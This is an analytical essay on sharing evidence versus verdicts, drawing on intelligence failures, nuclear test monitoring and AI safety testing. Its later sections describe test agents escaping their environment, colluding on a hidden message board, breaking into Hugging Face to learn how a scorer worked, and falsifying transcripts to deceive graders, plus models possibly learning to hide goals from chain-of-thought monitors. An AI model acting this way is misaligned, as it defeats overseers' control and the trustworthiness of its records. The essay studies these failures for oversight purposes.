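In September 2004, the CIA introduced more detailed source descriptions, partly to help analysts tell whether separate sources supported a claim or one source was being repeated. Earlier descriptions were often vague. For example, after the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to investigate the Niger story, it described him in its report only as a contact with "excellent access" and no established record. Under new procedures for National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies that supplied the information must check the reliability of their sources, and they take part in the drafting from the start.

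The rules on recalls changed because of the Iraqi National Congress source. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it applied to. They were using his information again by July, and it appeared in the October estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of the warning attended the meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the information came from this source. Defense HUMINT now reissues a fabricator's reports with the warning or recall notice attached electronically.

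A recall can still fail to reach the people who used the information. SIS withdrew two reports from another source on Iraq in July 2003, according to the Iraq Inquiry. The prime minister, Tony Blair, and his defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, learned of this only through Butler's review, published a year later. In October 2004, five months after the Americans recalled Curveball's reports, the British government announced that SIS had withdrawn a liaison service's reports on Iraqi biological agents, which it called seriously flawed (Hansard, 2004).

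At the time of the commission's 2005 report, American agencies still had no electronic way to find out which finished papers and briefings had used a particular source. Institutes will need a similar system if they base verdicts on one another's tests. When Singapore corrected its arithmetic score for the Llama model, everyone involved was working together. If the score had already influenced verdicts in other countries, Singapore would have needed a list of those verdicts.

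### Informants and tests

*Britain's Spy Machinery*, an article in the CIA's journal, notes that Butler and colleagues thought most causes of the British failure were specific to Iraq. The American commission, however, found systemic weaknesses. Even if the commission was right, AI testing differs from espionage because the institutes can examine the model itself, whereas Curveball's questioners could not see what he described. A log can be falsified, but a partner that doubts a score can usually run the tasks again. Each new run gives fresh evidence about the model, while another interview with Curveball would mainly have given the Americans more of his story.

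A partner without access to the model doesn't have this advantage. Most members of the institutes' network could not test Mythos, so they would have had to rely on British or American results, much as the CIA relied on German reports. Having the full log would have left them better off than the CIA was with its summaries, but they still could not have asked the model a new question.

When several institutes use the same AI judge, rerunning a test also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. But if the institutes say which judge they used, it is much easier to examine than Curveball was. A partner can give the judge a few hundred answers that people have already marked and count how many it gets wrong.

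## Nuclear test monitoring: shared data, separate judgements

The American agencies never saw transcripts of Curveball's interviews, only reports of what he had said. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives each member access to the original recordings from a worldwide network of instruments used to detect secret nuclear explosions, along with a standard analysis of the recordings. Each member then decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

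The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but is not in force. It takes effect only once 44 specified states have ratified it, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs the monitoring network and shares the data.

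### What each state receives

The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. CTBTO (2026) reported in February that 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and operating. The treaty's protocol, which the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden reproduces, sets the number of stations of each type:

| Type | Stations | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
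| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves in the air that are too low to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |

An underground explosion shakes the ground and may also leak xenon gas. Seismic and air-sampling stations can provide independent evidence, because a faulty seismometer can't cause an air sampler in another country to detect xenon.

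The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computer programs match signals from different stations and work out when and where each event happened. According to Pearce in *North Korea*, the first automatic list covers events that at least two of the 50 main seismic stations detected, and the final one is ready within six hours. Analysts then correct mistakes, such as a signal matched to the wrong event, and publish the results in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The bulletin has listed about 760,000 events in 25 years, according to the CTBTO.

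Another program screens out reviewed events that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear events. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect it to rule out 32 per cent of the reviewed events. Another 35 per cent are too small for the program to consider, and 19 per cent have too little data. The program considers the remaining 14 per cent but cannot rule them out, which does not make them suspected bombs.

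States can have all of this, including the raw signals. The treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) requires the centre to give every member "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything it stores. The centre must also give a number for how well each screened event meets the screening criteria. It therefore shares the equivalent of a log and a score, but does not decide what the event was. Under the protocol, the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties".

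### The same software in many countries

Few governments employ enough seismologists to work through raw signals every day. The rest can use the bulletins for free, and the CTBTO also trains their staff and installs computer systems in poorer countries. It provides a software package, NDC-in-a-Box, to the national data centres that advise governments. Keda (2025) explains in *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future* that the package can reproduce the Vienna centre's own processing.

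But a government that analyses Vienna's data with Vienna's software will usually get the same answer as Vienna. If the method puts an event in the wrong place, 50 national centres using it could all confirm the error. In the many-analyst experiments, teams chose their own methods, so their results at least showed how much the answer depended on that choice.

A state can also rely on the centre's judgement of which data deserve attention. In 2023, Belgian experts reviewed 463 measurements of radioactive particles in which the centre had flagged something, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*. They dismissed most of the detections as irrelevant and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest. The experts judged the flagged measurements for themselves, but such a review can't catch a measurement that the centre wrongly left unflagged.

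The protocol gives states some ways to avoid this. A state can ask the centre to apply the state's own screening criteria or install the state's own software, and the results then count as that state's product. States can also add data from their own satellites and stations. These rights are most useful to governments that already have experts.

### Did North Korea test a bomb in May 2010?

North Korea had announced nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009. In mid-May 2010, four stations in neighbouring countries detected traces of radioactive xenon or of the elements it decays into. Nuclear explosions produce these substances, but so do reactors and factories that make medical isotopes. Three of the stations, at Takasaki and Okinawa in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia, belonged to the treaty network. The fourth, at Geojin, was South Korea's own, as Jeffrey Lewis explained in The National Interest's *Did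 North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?*

Experts who looked at the Russian and Japanese data could not explain them, according to Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*. One of these experts, Lars-Erik De Geer of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, spent a year comparing the data with South Korean reports and weather records. The air had passed over North Korea a few days before it reached the stations. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012), De Geer concluded that the traces were consistent with a small nuclear test on 11 May.

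Radioactive substances decay at known rates, so their proportions show roughly when an explosion produced them. The particles and the xenon gave dates that barely agreed. De Geer found a possible explanation in a North Korean announcement of 12 May, which reported a successful nuclear fusion experiment. He proposed that two explosions had occurred in the same chamber about a month apart, leaving xenon of two ages in the samples. He estimated their size at 50 to 200 tonnes of TNT.

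Lewis thought this scenario extraordinarily artificial. Several radiochemists agreed with De Geer that the traces pointed to an explosion, though one of them thought a single explosion explained the data better. But they all used the same few air samples, so their support added no new evidence.

New evidence had to come from another kind of instrument. De Geer acknowledged that nobody had detected a seismic signal, but a missing signal is informative only if seismologists know how large an explosion the background noise could have hidden. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), of Columbia University, therefore looked for a station close enough to have recorded a small explosion. China and South Korea have about 100 seismic stations in the region, but outsiders have difficulty getting data from many of them, according to the university's news site, State of the Planet (2012). The three seismologists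 used MDJ, a station in north-east China that makes its data public but is not part of the treaty network. They concluded that no explosion anywhere near the size De Geer proposed could have occurred. Richards warned that a false alarm about a nuclear test could start a war.

In 2015, another team, Zhang and Wen, reported a tiny seismic event near the test site on 12 May 2010 and said it looked like an explosion. Two groups of experts, using different kinds of evidence, now believed that North Korea had tested a bomb, but their accounts conflicted in a way that a count of verdicts would not show. According to 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015), the event happened more than seven hours after the first news reports of the North Korean announcement. De Geer had used that announcement as evidence of a test, but it could hardly have reported the success of a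 test that happened later.

The Columbia seismologists then examined the event with a German colleague. Kim, Richards and colleagues' *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* placed it between 4 and 10 kilometres from the site of the 2009 test. To find its cause, the seismologists compared two kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards and mainly produces P waves, which compress the ground. An earthquake makes rock slide along a fault and produces relatively strong S waves, which shake the ground from side to side. The seismologists measured the ratio of P to S waves for known explosions and known earthquakes, again starting with data from MDJ, and checked which group the new event resembled. They concluded it was probably an earthquake. They published their measurements for the known events so that others could check the comparison.

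Three of the four stations behind the original claim therefore belonged to the treaty network, while much of the evidence against the claim came from a station outside it. The dispute is only partly settled. The seismic evidence counts heavily against an explosion of 50 to 200 tonnes, and the one signal that seemed to support a test now looks natural. A much smaller explosion is harder to exclude, the seismologists' results do not explain where the xenon came from, and satellite images were inconclusive. De Geer still defended his conclusion in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), but that was before Kim and colleagues published their analysis.

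### A faint signal from China

A more recent dispute shows what standard products can leave out. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, and China denied it. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. Eleven days later, he added that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. According to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, the locations he gave were well over 100 kilometres from the test site.

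Both of Floyd's statements can be true. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that level, so he said the data alone could not establish their cause. But someone who heard only the first statement would not have known there was a signal to examine.

Governments that relied on the standard products probably wouldn't have known either. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* in Arms Control Today, and the screening program skips events below 3.5. Only one station, in Kazakhstan, recorded the signal, and the first automatic list includes only events recorded by at least two.

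States with experts could still look at the raw record. Ben Dando of NORSAR, Norway's national data centre, said the ratio of the different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion (Connecticut Public, 2026). But because the signal was weak and came from one station, he thought it could also have been a natural event. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in photographs of the site.

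The American government had threatened to resume its own nuclear tests a few months before making the accusation, so others had good reason to want an independent check of the evidence. With access to the record, they could see that the disagreement was about how much to conclude from one weak signal.

In such cases, once the treaty is in force, it would also allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres around the suspicious event. The team could not include nationals of the accusing or accused state. In November 2026, about 250 experts practised an inspection in the Namibian desert, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

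### The Russian stations that stopped transmitting in 2019

The treaty leaves host countries in control of the stations. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Two days later, the two Russian radionuclide stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to Vienna, and others followed. Only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were transmitting by 13 August, and two more had resumed by 20 August, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*.

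Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, then said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was not the organisation's concern (The Moscow Times, 2019). The treaty would oblige Russia to provide the data, but it is not yet in force. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the James Martin Center in California, told DW (*What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*) that Russia had apparently stopped the transmissions to keep others from learning about the release of radiation.

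Separate breakdowns are a very unlikely explanation. The network requires each station to be online at least 98 per cent of the time, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. If each of seven stations is down 2 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that exactly five are down at a given moment is

21 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98² = 6.5 × 10⁻⁸,

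or about one in 15 million, where 21 is the number of ways to choose five stations from seven. This does not prove that Russia withheld the data on purpose, because a fault in a shared communications network could also have silenced all five. But it does mean that the failures almost certainly had a common cause, and an order from Moscow is one candidate.

Whoever runs an instrument therefore controls how complete the shared data are. An institute that tests a model has the same control over its logs. The CTBTO's members knew which stations should have been transmitting and noticed within days that they had stopped. But if an institute runs ten tests and shares the logs of eight, its partners may never learn that it ran the other two.

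Russia has since completed its part of the network. In November 2026, Floyd told the journalist Chernenko that Russia was operating its stations and sending their data to Vienna, even though it had revoked its ratification (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).

### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

Nuclear monitors detect well-understood physical signals. They can calculate how strongly a 100-tonne explosion would shake the ground at a given distance, so when a good station records no such shaking, they can treat that as evidence that no such explosion occurred. AI safety institutes can't calculate how capable a model might be despite failing every hacking exercise, because the result also depends on how well testers draw out the model's abilities. A shared log of a model's failures is therefore much weaker evidence that the model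 is safe than a quiet seismic record is that no large explosion occurred.

The monitors also have many more known cases. They can compare a suspicious tremor with earthquakes and announced explosions from the same region. An institute that wants to recognise a dangerous model has few, if any, confirmed examples.

Governments agreed on the types of instrument and their locations before they knew which country a particular station's data might implicate. The CTBTO also checks that every station meets the same technical standards. AI safety institutes, by contrast, have to keep changing their tests as models improve, so a government or company can more easily blame a new test for an unwelcome result.

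Finally, the signals from a nuclear test travel through ground and air that no company owns. China could not stop a station in Kazakhstan from recording a tremor on Chinese territory, and Japanese stations don't need North Korea's permission to sample air that has crossed it. But when a developer keeps its model on its own servers, an institute can test it only on the developer's terms. If the developer withdraws access or forbids the institute to pass on the log, other governments have no independent way to get the data.

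## Outside reviewers reading OpenAI's records in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers read OpenAI's records on terms the company set. They worked on its premises, used datasets its staff had assembled, and gave it the right to remove confidential material from their report.

The records concerned an attack that July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

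### Two reports published on the same day

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The outside reviewers published theirs the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), after spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

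| | OpenAI | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Subjects | The attack, earlier warning signs, causes in training, the company's response and plans | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation |
| Main reason for the attack | To find solutions to the exercises | To learn how the scorer worked |
| Falsified records | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors see | False entries in about 7 per cent of transcripts |

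Both reports attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a small part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Both also found that agents often began to cheat when they could not solve an exercise, and that they tried to deceive automated checks much more often than they tried to deceive people.

The two groups did not reach these conclusions independently. OpenAI used the outside reviewers' findings in its own analysis and commented on their drafts four times. The reviewers interviewed OpenAI's researchers but did not see the company's report before publication.

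OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 per cent. The outside reviewers cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible to solve in the intended way. Both figures can be true if models solved some of those exercises in an unintended way and the scorer accepted the answers.

OpenAI had concentrated on what the agents did and which systems they reached. The outside reviewers also counted the agents involved. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. These figures show that joining the attack was normal behaviour for agents that had found the board.

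The terms of the outside review excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so readers have only OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the hacking test, and they advised that it did not need to stop.

### Stolen answers, or a way past the scorer?

OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Press coverage in July, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had given the same explanation. The attack would have looked that way from Hugging Face's side because the agents downloaded private test data.

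The outsiders could also read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. These showed that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any exercise. Many did not submit these answers because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not solved the exercise in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how the exercises were solved, and the agents would have passed if they had submitted the answers.

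The figures behind this conclusion are weak. The reviewers had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both labels. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The reviewers had no time to check the labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

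The better evidence is that the agents already had the answers. METR and Redwood told Fortune that nearly all the agents' effort went into making those answers look legitimate (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also described attempts to trick the scorer, but it still explained the attack as an effort to steal solutions. An outsider could hardly have challenged that explanation without the agents' chains of thought.

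### What OpenAI gave the reviewers, and when

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services that day, and the end date because it was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. The reviewers could not confirm the start date, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. The period left out the agents' first message boards in May and their attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

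The reviewers did not get most of the transcripts until their last visit:

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

(Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which is why they amount to only 70,000 or so messages and files.)

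OpenAI staff had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and gave the reviewers about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. When the reviewers repeated their check, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a likely author.

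Institutes could borrow this method to check whether a partner has left runs out of a log. The recipient of a log usually can't tell, but the reviewers could, because they had two records of the same events. The check would not have revealed anything missing from both records, and both came from OpenAI. The agents had also gained control of the service that hosted the board by the time OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages but could not rule it out.

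OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so some of the others appear only as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They were in a position to know whether this was true, but readers cannot check it.

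The reviewers also could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a thorough investigation would need to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. The reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but without the model they could not find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

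The reviewers also could not examine the causes in training. OpenAI reported that attempts to get around the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Both findings may be right, but the review did not cover them, so nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

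### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter what the transcripts showed. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or show output that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST".

The reviewers found false entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All were small, obvious experiments, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. Even the later, specialised search missed the falsified entries of the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues said they could have overlooked subtler cases.

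OpenAI described the same problem more reassuringly, saying that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But the reviewers found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the company's graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the reviewers never saw succeed. A partner that had only OpenAI's conclusion would probably have trusted the transcripts more than it should have.

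A false entry misleads everyone who reads it. In the earlier example, a model scores 32 per cent on an institute's 100 hacking exercises, against a threshold of 35. If the model faked success on every attempt at seven exercises it had failed, the score would rise to 39 per cent, and if it faked failure on seven it had always solved, the score would fall to 25. Ten institutes could each apply a sound scorer to the log and agree on the wrong figure. The model would have supplied part of the evidence about itself, much as Curveball did, and the institutes would be in a worse position than his questioners if they believed the log was a neutral recording.

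The reviewers could detect the falsified entries because the agents discussed their experiments openly in their chains of thought, and the transcripts showed how they prepared the false entries. An institute that removed the chains of thought before sharing a log, perhaps to protect a developer's secrets, would also remove some of the best evidence that the log was false.

A record that the agents can't reach is safer still. Hugging Face had its own traces of the attack, and OpenAI confirmed the link between the two incidents partly by comparing stolen passwords and access keys. OpenAI found two in its agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced. Another reading of OpenAI's transcripts could not have provided this independent evidence.

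### One AI model read most of the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take more than 30 years of full-time work even if each were only that long. The reviewers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers checked what they could by hand.

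GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time. It left out a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used a stolen login to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

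The second copy was a poor choice for a second opinion because it was likely to share the first copy's bias. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. They worried that reading about agents working together might make the model more inclined to protect those agents.

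The results also depended on how broadly the reviewers defined the behaviour they were looking for. Using a strict definition, GPT-5.6 Sol found that at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used a looser definition that included other ways of deceiving the scorer.

The reviewers could measure their errors where they had correct answers to compare with. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times and found a typical error of 12 seconds, although the largest error was about nine hours. They had no similar set of correct answers for the agents' motives.

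If several institutes received the same log, each would have the same difficulty reading so much text. If they all had GPT-5.6 Sol read it, their interpretations would share its blind spots, even if they kept their discussions separate. Using a model from another company would help only partly, since leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. It might also be hard to arrange, because OpenAI would presumably be reluctant to send unpublished transcripts to a competitor's servers.

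### Was the review independent?

Critics said no other industry would call such a review independent. OpenAI decided what the reviewers saw and could redact their report. If it disliked the result, it could also refuse to invite them back or stop giving them free credit.

The reviewers acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment for the work beyond the credit, and OpenAI gave the reviewers more data each time they showed that something was missing.

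The report's content also counts in its favour, because reviewers who were simply repeating OpenAI's account would not have contradicted it on motive or reported that some of the company's transcripts contained false entries. The pressure more likely affected what the reviewers emphasised and how strongly they put it. Outsiders can't measure that effect because OpenAI and the reviewers have not published the earlier drafts.

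The critics are right that nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI. The review offered a partly independent interpretation of the company's records, which is useful but doesn't protect against gaps or errors in the records.

It is unclear whether any government institute received the logs. Wijk and colleagues do not mention one. OpenAI did not name one either when it described its response, though it named the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and the maker of the software that the agents had exploited. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but this does not show that the FBI saw OpenAI's transcripts. METR has worked with the British institute and advises the European Union's AI Office, but it read the records on OpenAI's premises and did not control them. An institute that had only the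 two published reports could not check their two explanations of the attack against the transcripts.

### Reviewing an analysis without the records

A few months earlier, OpenAI had asked for a different kind of review. It had discovered a mistake in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Some of the AI graders that set the rewards could see the models' chains of thought. Penalizing a model for what it writes there may teach it to leave out its real reasons, and people who monitor the chains of thought would then lose a warning sign. OpenAI investigated and concluded that serious harm was unlikely.

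In May 2026 OpenAI reportedly asked METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, to review this analysis. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. Redwood judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It estimated a chance of perhaps 3 per cent that the mistake had taught the models not to mention worrying goals.

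OpenAI had two main arguments. The graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the chains of thought, and a measure of how easily people could monitor the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood replied that a grader's bias could be too small to show up in the first comparison and still matter if the training was long enough. For example, suppose the affected graders handled 1.5 per cent of the training, and seeing the chain of thought changed 1 per cent of their decisions. If the training covered ten trillion tokens, the affected part would be

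0.015 × 0.01 × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10⁹,

or 1.5 billion tokens. Ten trillion was Redwood's guess, because OpenAI treats the true figure as a commercial secret. OpenAI had run experiments in which similar amounts of training did not noticeably change the chains of thought, but they did not test whether a model would stop mentioning rare, worrying goals.

Elsewhere in the review, Redwood multiplied 1.5 per cent by 0.1 per cent and got 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Any reader can correct this error because Redwood published the calculation, but Redwood could not check the figures that OpenAI did not share.

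The review improved OpenAI's analysis. Redwood Research had struggled to judge the first draft because important facts were missing, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. Redwood then described how far its verdict depended on trust. Readers who assume that the missing facts support OpenAI will find the analysis very reasonable, while those who suspect OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people will not find it convincing at all.

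Adding reviewers would not change this if they all received the same document. Greenblatt contributed substantially to Redwood's review and was one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so the two episodes had a reviewer in common.

In the summer, access to the transcripts let the outside reviewers reject OpenAI's explanation of the attack. In May, Redwood could only describe what might have gone wrong. It suggested that a model might have mentioned dangerous goals in one of every thousand affected transcripts and then learned to hide those goals. OpenAI staff replied that this was unlikely but that they could not share their reasons.

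## What institutes may pass on, and arrangements between logs and verdicts

OpenAI's staff could not give Redwood their reasons, and government institutes often face similar limits on what they can share with one another. An institute may want its partners to check a test but be unable to send them the log.

### Why an institute may have to keep a log to itself

The British institute tests models before release only because developers allow it. It has no legal power to compel access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A log can show how an unreleased model reasons and which prompts defeat its safeguards, and a company may not want nine other institutes to have those details. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) warned in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies might be less willing to allow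 tests if they knew the results would be shared more widely. If an institute lost access to the next model because it had shared a log, its partners would get neither a log nor a verdict.

The developer's government may object too. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain regained access in October, but before passing on a log, its institute now has to consider how Washington would react.

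Some logs contain dangerous information. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give the American centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The log of such a test may contain answers about weapons that the public version's safeguards would block, along with the prompts that produced them. The centre's agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and few foreign staff could see those records.

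Finally, a log contains the test questions. If they end up in a developer's training data, a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers. An institute that shares only its verdict avoids most of these risks, which makes the verdict the easy choice even when a log would be more useful.

### What researchers and institutes recommend

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a scheme for the two institutes with the best access to models. It asks whether a piece of information is a company's property, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. The answers sort information into three groups:

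| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early research results | Results of pre-release tests, before the model is out |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Results of the same tests, once the model is out | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Results of tests after release | Companies' technical secrets |
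| Definitions of an AI incident | Detailed test methods, risk estimates and forecasts | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

An institute could still share items from the last group with one trusted ally. Thurnherr doesn't separate logs from verdicts, but she notes that the level of detail matters.

She also warns of a research "monoculture". If institutes share too much, or avoid all duplication, nobody may scrutinise a method before everyone depends on it. Her scheme does not account for this risk. She would share standards and software by default, although these give institutes the same blind spots, and she puts the test results that could expose those blind spots in the other two groups. Institutes that followed the scheme strictly could all adopt the same faulty scorer and have no logs to reveal the fault.

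The Canadian institute is more open. In its 2026 post, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends transparency by default, with "selective disclosure" for three audiences. The public should learn enough to understand a result, but nothing that would help someone misuse a model. Trusted bodies, including the network's members, could receive more sensitive material, such as records of how testers got around a model's safeguards. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. If a dataset is too dangerous to share, the evaluator can describe how it was made and checked, and perhaps add invented examples.

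The post also calls for evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer, but not for them to disclose whether they had seen another evaluator's results before reaching their own. A reader would need to know this before counting the two sets of results as separate opinions.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the joint guidance from the network, NAAIMES, sets no rule about who may receive evaluators' logs. It recommends labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run. A partner that received only the list of labels could still count the final runs and ask why any were left out of a score.

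The guidance calls for uniform scoring but lets evaluators vary the prompts and settings when they want to measure the most a model can do. This leaves room for useful differences like those on the SQuAD reading test. The guidance also recommends that evaluators check AI judges against human marks and consider using several judges, which limits the risk of relying on a common scorer. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, which produce some of the most sensitive logs. Members intend to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

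### What Britain and the United States disclosed about their exchanges

TechRadar's *US and UK sign deal to partner on AI research* reports that in April 2024 the two governments agreed to share information on AI testing and exchange expert staff. That June, Anthropic disclosed that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the American one. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

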